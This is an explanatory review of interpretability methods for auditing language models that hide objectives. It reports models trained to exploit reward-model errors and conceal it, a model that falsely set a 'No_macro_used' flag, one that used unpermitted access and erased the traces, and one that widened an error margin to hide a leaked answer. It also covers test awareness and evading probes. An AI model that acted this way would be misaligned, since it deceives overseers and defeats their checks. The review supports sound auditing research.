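In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, which score a system's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe how it was made. Its training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, but others are dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. Users can notice odd results, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe, but the model won't tell them the reason.

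Four teams then audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Bricken and colleagues later made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed when that text left them out. The autoencoder may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search the training data.

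Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the audit in 2026 with tools trained only on generic text. Their auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to establish that the model knew its odd behaviour exploited documented errors in reward models. Agents that could talk to the model and use an NLA succeeded without seeing any training data. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found the behaviour described as an instance of "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They yielded features for particular preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of errors in reward models.

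This is one of the best results for any interpretability tool, because the model was concealing its objective and the NLA's training text never mentioned the study. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so an activation about chocolate in a recipe could have led it to draw on its own knowledge of the study, even if the audited model was not representing the study at that moment. The lead is useful either way to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but an overseer would need a further test to find out why the model put chocolate in this recipe.

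The NLA's success also depended on which layer it read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often named individual preferences but did not mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier work to guide this choice. Access to training data sometimes made the tool unnecessary. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no advantage.

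### Comparison with simpler methods

Testing a tool on one model can't show how well it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and hard-coding the answers to tests and presenting the result as a complete solution. They trained each model on either example conversations showing the behaviour or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either to imitate replies with the confessions removed or with a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

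An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right. With nothing but ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools didn't use the models' internals at all. In each of them, a second model writes a varied set of prompts and the agent reads what comes back:

- **Text completion** gives the model plain text to continue, without the format of a conversation. The agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs.
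- **User sampling** has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The agent succeeded in 53.2% of runs.
- **Prefilling** writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue from there. The agent succeeded in 51.6% of runs.

These methods work because training a model to keep a secret mostly affects what it writes as an assistant. The interpretability tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. On average, they helped only with the models that were easiest to audit:

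| How researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained the model not to confess | Average effect of interpretability tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | Down 3.8 points |

Some interpretability tools helped more with particular models than their averages suggest. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user brought up specific legislation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it also did so in 15 runs with prefilling, which is not an interpretability tool. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the interpretability tools helped the agent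 find that, while user sampling revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. In user sampling, the model wrote messages from imaginary users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test how the model treated such users.

Some of the failures were the investigating agent's fault. On the model that hard-codes tests, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might have followed it up, which could have changed the comparison. Other tools misled the agent. Steering the models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, so an overseer who used steering to extract a confession could get a false one. The agent's success rate with this tool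 fell to 22.3%.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had reached a similar result with three kinds of secret: a word, an encoded instruction and the user's gender. They trained models to use the secret but deny knowing it, then had a small language model guess it. When they asked the models for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling led to the right guess over 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender. Logit-lens readings and autoencoder features also led to better guesses than the conversation alone, but the improvement was smaller. None of the methods worked well for the secret word.

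Their explanation for the weaker results is that a model can refuse a question without first recalling the answer, in which case the activations contain nothing to find. The tools did better on ordinary requests, where the model had to use the secret to reply. If an agent denies having skipped a test, the best place for an overseer to look for its knowledge of the skipped test may be the activations from when it was deciding what to run, rather than those from the denial.

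The simpler methods have limits too. On AuditBench's hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and been penalised for confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors without access to the models' internals couldn't identify those that were deliberately underperforming. There is clearly a need for interpretability tools, but so far they have mostly found secrets that simpler methods could also find. The NLA's discovery of the fictional Oxford study is the clearest exception.

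### Why planted behaviours may be easy to read

The scores on planted secrets may also be too high, because the usual way of planting them leaves traces that a naturally acquired behaviour might not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran random web text through models before and after fine-tuning and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The average difference over the first five tokens showed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". When they added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a physicist, the model started writing baking instructions.

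Minder and colleagues also gave these readings to an AI agent. It was more than twice as good as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. They suspect the trace comes from a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to represent the subject shared by all the training examples even when it is irrelevant. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, though some models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

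Cywiński and colleagues ran into the same problem. In an earlier draft, they trained the secret-word models only on the word game, and interpretability tools were unrealistically good at finding the word. The published results come from models they retrained with ten times as much unrelated conversation.

But unrelated data may not be a dependable remedy. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk much harder to find in two, made it much easier to find in two, and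 made little difference in four.

How easily the tools could identify a quirk depended heavily on the training method, even though the behaviour was equally strong. The most realistic method mixed the quirk into the preference data that the original developers had used, instead of adding it afterwards. This usually produced some of the models whose quirks were hardest to identify. Another method trained a fresh model on the answers of a model that already had the quirk. An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that artificial training text leaves a signature in the first model that its ordinary answers do not pass on.

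The tools usually worked best when they could compare a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. Auditors of real models often have no such version, because training may have produced the worrying behaviour gradually over many stages.

These models have only about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food is very different from a concealed objective, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to large models. The variation is more useful because it shows that a tool's success rate on planted secrets depends partly on how the researchers planted them. Nobody knows which method best resembles the way a model might come to hide something on its own. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measures of how realistic such models are and finds that these measures correlate with how easily auditors can find the planted behaviour, though it doesn't show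 that realism causes the difference. It also recommends against mixing in ordinary conversation, which Cywiński and colleagues did to make their models more realistic.

This objection applies somewhat less to the model with the fictional Oxford study, because the researchers mixed its invented documents into a larger body of text and then used reinforcement learning. But many of the auditing results for NLAs depend on this single model.

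### Whether a model suspects a test

When a developer audits a model before release, it has no known answer to check the auditors' findings against. Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it "experimented with" activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features in its alignment assessment. It also used NLAs, which helped explain the calculator result that the model had left out of its answer.

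The most systematic use of NLAs on Opus 4.6 was to measure evaluation awareness, meaning an internal representation that the model is being tested, whether or not it says so. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is poor evidence of how it will behave in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise against relying on asking the model afterwards whether it thought the task was a test, because the question may lead it to notice clues it had missed during the task, and because a deceptive model could lie.

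The researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, used the NLA to describe the activation at each token, and had another model judge whether any description referred to a test. If even one did, they counted the transcript as showing test awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, it never voiced suspicion. It voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts for only one evaluation, which tested whether it would resort to blackmail.

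The 5% line comes from a comparison with ordinary use. The NLA measure flagged 2 of 50 internal coding sessions, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 sessions, though, the true rate could be nearly 14%, so an evaluation just above the line might not differ from ordinary use. The measure is also very sensitive to errors, because it counts a transcript as aware if even one of 50 descriptions is flagged. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake, and with a 1% chance, almost 40% would.

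It is also unclear how much suspicion some of the flagged descriptions imply. One was that the activation was consistent with the format of SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming problems. The audited model could have recognised that format without suspecting that it was being tested. The recognition might also have come from the verbalizer rather than the audited model.

### Changing how much a scenario looks like a test

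Since nobody can observe what the model believes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used three manipulations that should change the belief in a known direction, and checked whether the NLA measure followed:

1. They compared evaluations with real use, as described above. Awareness was generally higher in the evaluations.
2. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. Awareness was lower or unchanged in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.
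3. They steered the model with a pattern computed from prompts that do and do not state that a test is under way. Across six evaluations, adding the pattern always increased measured awareness and subtracting it always reduced it.

The first two manipulations change the text, so a verbalizer that only recognised the format of a benchmark would produce the same results. Steering is a useful addition because it can leave the prompt unchanged. But it adds a pattern for testing to the activations, and a working verbalizer should then mention testing. The steering experiment therefore shows that the NLA can read the concept, but not that the model had formed the belief on its own in the unsteered transcripts.

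Together, the results are good reason to use the measure to compare evaluations, which is all Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim. They warn that a reading of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

The blackmail test shows that a low NLA reading is not good evidence that a model doesn't suspect it is being tested. In this scenario, the model learns that an engineer is about to have it replaced and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, while an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across the whole evaluation, however, the NLA measure found awareness less often than the model openly stated it, so it missed some suspicions that were written in the transcripts.

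Part of the reason is the sampling. If the model states its suspicion in 20 tokens of a 3,000-token reply, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 28% chance of including any of them. But the descriptions did not mention a test even when the researchers looked at tokens right next to the stated suspicion, and taking more samples would not fix that. This was one of the few cases in which they had something close to a known answer, because the model had written its suspicion down. If the NLA can miss a suspicion that the model is about to state, it could well miss one that the model never states.

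### Awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

For its next major model, Anthropic took verbalizer readings at the token just before each of the model's turns in simulated audits, after removing scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports no sign that the model was aware of being tested in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%, most of it unspoken. As a control, much larger than the one for Opus 4.6, Anthropic took readings in about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding sessions and found unspoken awareness in 7, or roughly 0.3%. It adds that the rate of false readings could be higher in higher-stakes real work, which would look more like the audits.

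How common awareness seems depends on whether one counts turns or conversations. Of the separate conversations, 71.3% showed no unspoken awareness, and the other 28.7% might have.

Anthropic also built a linear probe for evaluation awareness and found it "somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated" with the verbalizer's results. The weak correlation is a concern because two good measures of the same belief should agree most of the time. The card presents four examples that the verbalizer flagged and that also scored in the probe's top 5%, and it treats this agreement as a reason for more confidence. But even if the two tools' results were unrelated, about 5% of the turns that the verbalizer flagged would fall in the probe's top 5% by chance. The examples are also plausible because the scenarios really were artificial. In one, a user of a shopping assistant on an illegal marketplace tries to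 buy weapons-grade uranium.

Whether suspecting a test changed the model's behaviour matters more to an overseer than whether the model had the suspicion. Anthropic tested this on an earlier version of Mythos Preview by suppressing three patterns, which represented being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions from a developer and to help with misuse, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. The increase in harmful compliance suggests, without relying on the model's self-reports, that some of its good behaviour depended on representations of being tested or watched. The limited effects are harder to interpret, because the suppression may have left some of the suspicion in place.

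### Actions that Claude Mythos Preview concealed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retell another case from the Mythos Preview audit that closely resembles an agent falsely claiming to have passed its tests. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" near the top of its script. The NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a presumed grader. The model's visible output contained none of this reasoning.

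Anyone who read the script could see that the variable was false. The NLA added evidence that the model had put it there to deceive, rather than, say, writing the line first and forgetting to change it. An automatic grader that only looked for the variable would have missed both the falsehood and the intent. The evidence of intent is suggestive, but as with the calculator result, the verbalizer itself may have inferred a trick from the mismatch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their steering experiment on the odd-number task, not on this case.

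The system card describes two cases of concealment in real coding sessions at Anthropic. The company calls such cases "rare". It says they came from earlier versions and that it has "not observed this particular behavior in the final version".

In one case, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a workaround that gave it access it was not supposed to have, and designed the workaround to remove itself after running. The model wrote in a code comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean, which Anthropic concedes is "technically a plausible justification". But sparse autoencoder features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as the model removed the traces, and the verbalizer described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

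The log already showed what the model had done, so the tools were useful mainly for checking its stated reason. Two kinds of tool pointed to concealment, and they probably don't make all the same errors. But a concealment feature could be active either because the model intended to hide something or because it recognised that the code looked like an attempt to do so. It would help to know how often the same features are active when a model deletes temporary files for ordinary reasons.

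Another experiment in the card shows that a feature's label can mislead. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active in a session where the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. When Anthropic suppressed the feature, the model did the task by ordinary means. When Anthropic moderately strengthened the feature, the model also searched less, because it refused more often. Anthropic believes that such features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. Strong activation could therefore precede either misconduct or a refusal.

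In the other case of concealment, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. Its search was too broad and returned the answer. The model did not disclose this. It submitted the leaked figure and widened the margin of error to avoid suspicion, writing that the margin should be "tight but not implausibly tight".

Here the written reasoning was enough to expose the deception. The tools added a reason to think that the original search was an honest mistake. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, and features for cheating became active only after the answer appeared. An overseer might reasonably be more lenient about the search, but the absence of a feature is weak evidence.

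Anthropic drew this kind of conclusion again in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. It writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". If so, the model's failure to mention them would often be insincere rather than an oversight. But "aware" may be too strong a word for what features can show. A model trained on a lot of text about computer security could represent an action as something people forbid without applying that to its own conduct. In the same card, Anthropic describes the model's rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized".

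Outside readers have questioned how reliable such assessments are. *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, a commentary on a related model, notes that Anthropic found more openly stated awareness in Opus 4.8 than in its recent models, while results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, showed the opposite. Anthropic concluded that the Petri result was wrong. If two methods disagree about suspicions the model states openly, measuring unstated ones will be even harder.

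*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the system they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This criticism applies fairly well to the NLA audits, in which Claude models investigated the target and graded the results. An outside auditor could reduce this risk by having a different developer's model judge the descriptions, but the verbalizer would still be a copy of the model under study.

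## What must be established about a tool before an overseer relies on it?

Before using a probe to check the message "all tests passed", an overseer should try it on messages already known to be honest or dishonest. In the positive cases, the agent read test output that showed a failure and still reported complete success. The negative cases should look as similar as possible. For instance, the agent might have seen two failures, fixed the code, rerun the tests and honestly reported a pass. Without cases like this, a probe that only responds to the word "failed" earlier in the text could score well.

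The tester also has to decide what counts as a positive case. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of detectors for cheating by code-writing models, separates attempted shortcuts from successful ones, where the code passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. A detector trained only on successful cheating might miss failed attempts, which an overseer would also want to know about. In an earlier study that *hacktrace* discusses, the labels recorded only whether a cheating model or a control model had written the code, so a detector could have scored well by identifying the model rather than the cheating. The equivalent mistake with our test message would be to label every false report a lie, even when the agent had accidentally filtered the failures out of its log.

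A tool's good score means little if a simpler method does as well. The text monitor that Yang and colleagues built caught about 87% of unfaithful claims by reading the record, so a probe is useful mainly if it catches some of the rest. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment in which a model learned to cheat at simple arithmetic. The cheating was often obvious from the output. Hidden cheating, where a probe would have helped most, almost never appeared. A probe's score on obvious cheating is therefore weak evidence of its value to an overseer who already reads the output.

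The tester should also run controls that contain no relevant information, such as random directions or a verbalizer that receives no activations. Al Zami and colleagues found that a random direction can score well above 0.5 on a small dataset.

### Whether a tool's confidence means anything

Verbalizers write fluent sentences whether or not they have found anything, so an overseer needs a calibrated measure of confidence, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to get a confidence score from four oracles, using models trained to keep one of 20 words secret. Combining the 20 words with 100 prompts and three questions gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle.

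The table gives the range across the four oracles. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The AUROC measures how well the confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
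| Probability of the answer it wrote | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Scores for each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

An oracle's own confidence rating was useless for judging its answers. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" almost every time and was right 22% of the time. Scoring a list of possible answers worked best, partly because oracles that answered freely often gave generic words such as "secret" or "password". With the list, at least 90% of the answers in the more confident half were right.

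An overseer of a coding agent could make such a list: all tests passed, some failed, or the agent never ran them. But this method always picks something from the list, and every model in the study had a secret to find. The results therefore don't show how confident an oracle would be about an honest agent, which an overseer would need to know to estimate how often false alarms would occur.

An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidates, so Torrielli and colleagues suggest checking the most confident answers first, using either the answer's probability or the agreement among samples. This is a reasonable way to choose leads. But to turn the agreement into a well-calibrated probability, they used five secret words they already knew to adjust how randomly the oracle samples its answers. An auditor can't do the same for an undiscovered objective, because they have no known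 examples of it.

### Blind spots that training can create

High confidence doesn't help if the tool has learned to overlook something. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an oracle on activations from the model it will inspect can backfire. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret while giving hints about it, then trained oracles on activations from these copies and from the original model.

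Oracles trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret only 35%. These figures come from copies trained only on the word game. When the researchers also trained copies to refuse direct questions about the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller.

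The information had reached the oracle, since a linear probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify the word far more often than chance. Undoing the changes training had made to the oracle's middle layers partly restored its ability to name the word. The failing oracles were often confident in a wrong word, so checking their confidence might not have exposed the problem.

The oracle may have learned to treat the secret as background because the secret left a trace throughout its training but naming it was never the right answer. A tool could overlook a hidden objective in the same way if the objective influences everything the model does. The experiment used one fairly small model and five words, and such blind spots are not inevitable. The NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used found a hidden objective even though its verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model.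 A sensible precaution is to compare the tool with one trained on an earlier version of the model. Testers can also plant a known secret in a copy of the model and see whether the tool reports it.

### Where to look, what it costs and whether the signal matters

The best layer to read differs between models. Torrielli and colleagues got 41% accuracy from their Qwen3.6-27B oracle when they read activations three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% halfway through. For Gemma 2 9B, the best of the three depths they tested was a quarter of the way through. They could compare depths because they knew the secret words. An overseer who picks a layer without testing it on known cases could easily read the wrong one and wrongly conclude that a model is hiding nothing.

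An NLA that writes about 500 tokens per activation would have to write a billion tokens a week to describe every token of 10,000 final messages of 200 tokens each. A linear probe takes almost no compute per token once the activations are available, so it makes sense to run the probe on everything and the verbalizer only on what the probe flags. But then the verbalizer won't describe the cases that the probe missed, and neither tool covers the earlier steps of the job if both read only the final message.

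The overseer also needs to know whether the model uses what the tool finds. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical example in which Basu and colleagues found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well they could detect hazards from a model's internal representations and how well its output dealt with them. Researchers have tested this in individual cases by suppressing a pattern and checking whether the model's behaviour changes, but such tests are not yet a routine part of validating a detector.

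All of these results can stop holding when the model is updated. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, fitted probes to small models and then continued training the models. Within 1,500 training steps, the probes performed close to chance. The information was still present in a changed form, and a conversion calculated from pairs of old and new activations, without any labels, restored the probes' performance. Duan, whose work Dingeto cites, found the same problem and repair in models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The repair takes little effort, but an overseer can confirm that it worked only by rerunning the known cases, and needs to do so after every update.

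### A protocol for the test message

Suppose a company's coding agent reports complete success 10,000 times a week. Its full test suite is too slow to rerun every time, so a text monitor reads the logs and the company wants a probe to catch some of what the monitor misses. The company could proceed as follows, with numbers chosen for illustration:

1. **Define the target.** A positive case is a report of complete success by an agent that had read output showing a failure in the code it submitted.
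2. **Collect cases.** Give the agent realistic tasks, plant failures in some of them, and rerun every suite. Keep 1,000 honest reports and 200 positive cases that the text monitor missed. If the monitor catches 87%, this takes about 1,540 positive cases.
3. **Fix the settings.** Using separate cases, choose the layer and the tokens, and set the threshold to flag 1% of honest reports. Write these down, along with a pass mark, such as catching 30% of the positive cases.
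4. **Test once.** Run the probe on the cases from step 2, next to a random direction. Include kinds of false report that the probe's training left out. If anyone changes the settings after seeing the results, collect new cases.
5. **Test for use.** Suppress the pattern that the probe detects and check whether the agent becomes less likely to return to the failing code.
6. **Act on flags.** Rerun the full suite on the submitted version whenever the probe flags a report.
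7. **Start again after an update.** Stop using the readings until the probe has passed on the new model.

Suppose the probe catches 80 of the 200 positive cases and flags 10 of the 1,000 honest reports. The true detection rate is then probably between 33% and 47%, and the false alarm rate between 0.5% and 1.8%. If 1 in 100 of the reports that the text monitor clears is a positive case, then in 10,000 cleared reports the probe catches about 40 of the 100 positive cases and flags about 99 of the 9,900 honest reports.

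So the company reruns 139 suites and finds 40 false reports, whereas 139 suites picked at random would probably contain one or two. The detector is very useful here, even though it misses the other 60 false reports. The lack of a flag is therefore no reason to skip a test that the company would otherwise have run.

If the rerun passes, the company accepts the work and records a false alarm. If it fails, the company rejects the work and saves the log and activations. An engineer then checks whether the agent had seen the failure. If a filter had removed it, the company fixes the filter. If the agent did see the failure, it may still have misread it. The engineer can repeat the task after telling the agent that someone will rerun the tests. A more honest report the second time would suggest that the agent had taken into account what the overseer could find out.

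The company also needs to look for false reports that the probe misses. It could rerun 300 unflagged jobs a week, but it would be slow to notice if the probe stopped working. Over ten weeks, the company would find about 18 false reports if the probe still caught 40% of false reports, and about 30 if the probe caught none. It would notice a breakdown much sooner by planting 50 new failures a week that lead to false reports, though planted cases may be easier to detect than natural ones.

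No published study has completed all seven steps for a lie detector on a working coding agent. Most results for existing tools cover only parts of steps 2 and 4.

### Training models so that tools can read them

Dingeto proposes making the model itself easier to read instead of building a better verbalizer. The proposal starts from an audit of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, in which replacing one specific claim in a description with a false alternative detectably changed the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the audit detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time. Even so, a good reconstruction is weak evidence for the details in a description, as Denamganaï also found.

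The method, called RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the model during training. Each one reads an activation and has to recover some chosen content, such as which words appeared recently. Training minimises

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × predictors' loss

where w sets how much readability counts. To lower the second term, the model has to keep the chosen content in a form that a linear probe can read. A newly trained probe, separate from these predictors, then tests whether it did.

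On Pythia-160M, a very small language model, RECAP made 64 chosen words readable with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without it. The increase in language-modelling loss was too small to distinguish from zero, but it became substantial with 512 words. A probe could then check a verbalizer's statements about these words. It ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 on the ordinary model. When Dingeto inserted false claims chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the probe still scored 0.95 on the RECAP model but fell to chance on the ordinary model.

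The benefit covers only the content that developers choose in advance. On words outside that content, the RECAP model was no easier to check than the ordinary one. Developers can add this property to a finished model only by training it further, and it fades within a few hundred steps of later training unless they maintain it.

The result of the latest test run would be a good choice of content to train a coding agent to keep readable, because the log supplies the correct label automatically. But this training could make it harder to judge whether a report is sincere, because the agent would represent the result whether or not it used it. Dingeto found that changing the activation that held the chosen content barely affected the model's behaviour. Finding "2 failed" with a probe while the agent writes "passed" would therefore be weaker evidence of a lie than the same finding in a model that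 had formed the representation for its own use.

### Using the signal in training

A developer whose probe catches false reports may be tempted to train the agent by penalising it whenever the probe fires. The agent can avoid the penalty by reporting honestly, or by changing in any other way that stops the probe from firing. If the probe flags fewer reports after this training, the agent may be lying less or the probe may be missing more lies. The developer can't tell which from the probe alone, because the detection rate measured before training no longer applies.

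Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, has published the most detailed evidence on how serious this is. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use internal signals to train models of up to 32 billion parameters to avoid expressing or relying on certain concepts. For example, a model that screens job applications might still represent an applicant's gender but must not base its decision on it.

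TIME's report on the work, Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes an experiment in which models solved mathematics puzzles with access to an answer file they were told not to open. Models learned to open it almost every time under ordinary training, but almost never did when training included a penalty based on a probe for cheating. The effect carried over to chess problems, where the model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time and the model trained with it less than 1% of the time.

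An overseer can observe whether the model opens a file, so this drop in cheating is not just a drop in the probe's readings. The probe stayed largely reliable after training when the researchers used its score only to reward or penalise what the model had written. It got substantially worse when training could also adjust the activations directly to lower the score, even though the model had stopped cheating. A new linear probe fitted after training could detect the concept again in most settings. In another experiment, on harmful answers, Fel and colleagues took the signal from a frozen copy of the original model. At the same level of usefulness, this reduced harm more than probes they kept updating, and it left the trained model easier to monitor.

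These results weaken the view that training on an internal signal always ruins it, and so does an earlier Goodfire project. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes as a reward to reduce a language model's false statements, and Goodfire reports that the probe still worked as a monitor afterwards. The LessWrong post *goodfire and training on interpretability* makes the usual objection that continued pressure on any interpretability technique eventually degrades it. The experiments can't rule this out for longer training or for frontier systems, which Booth estimates are roughly 300 times the size of the models tested.

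Refitting a probe also requires new labelled examples of the behaviour. Goodfire's researchers could label examples by checking whether a model had opened the answer file. But an overseer who worries about hidden intentions may have no labelled examples from the new model, and so no way to tell whether the refitted probe works.

Developers who use internal signals in training should therefore keep at least one interpretability tool out of training. They should also avoid using that tool to choose between versions of the model, since repeated selection is also a form of optimisation. To train against false test reports, they don't need a probe, because they can rerun the tests and reward the agent for reporting the result correctly.

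### Who runs the tool

Normally, only the developer can run these checks. A probe requires the model's activations, and building an oracle or an NLA usually requires the model's weights to fine-tune a copy. Developers have good reason to guard the weights, since anyone who obtains them can run the model without its safeguards. But an auditor who can only chat with the model has to trust the developer about what the tools found. Chat access may also be inadequate for the audit itself, as in the exercise where auditors without access to the internals failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

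An auditor could work on the developer's premises, or send a probe for the developer to run. Sending a probe protects the weights, but the auditor can't easily confirm which version of the model produced the readings. The auditor could partly solve this by mixing in test cases whose answers the developer doesn't know. If the readings on those cases are right, the tool probably works as claimed, though the developer could still select which real transcripts to submit. The auditor would also have to ask whether any part of the model's training used the tool, because no reading can reveal that.

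Much of this work now also depends on other AI systems, such as the Claude models that judged the descriptions in the NLA audits. An auditor can use another developer's model as a judge and can also grade a sample by hand. Konrad and colleagues want independent reviewers, such as regulators or accredited auditors, to examine both the evidence and how developers produced it. For interpretability, this should include the failed attempts, because someone who tries 50 layers and prompts and reports only the best result can make a poor tool look good.

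### How far to rely on interpretability

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic case in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI systems that would very probably reveal problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He gave 2027 as Anthropic's target for interpretability that can reliably detect most problems in a model. He argued that the work is urgent because very powerful systems may arrive before anyone understands how they work.

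In a 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that any current approach, including interpretability, will provide highly reliable evidence that an advanced system is not deceptive. Today's tools leave part of the computation unexplained, so failing to find deception doesn't show that there is none. He still supports the research, because an imperfect tool can add to a set of safeguards that fail in different ways.

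The evidence so far fits Nanda's view better. The probe in the protocol above misses 60% of its targets and is worth having only because other checks continue. But Amodei was describing a goal, and the tools may improve a great deal.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers can already understand most neurons in very large language models. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggested that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity) have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the reactions in *I Can See Everything*, considers this important work but rejects the conclusion that interpretability is close to solved. Understanding neurons better could make better detectors possible, but someone would still have to measure a detector's error rate on a new kind of lie. Barez and colleagues find it unclear whether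 current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

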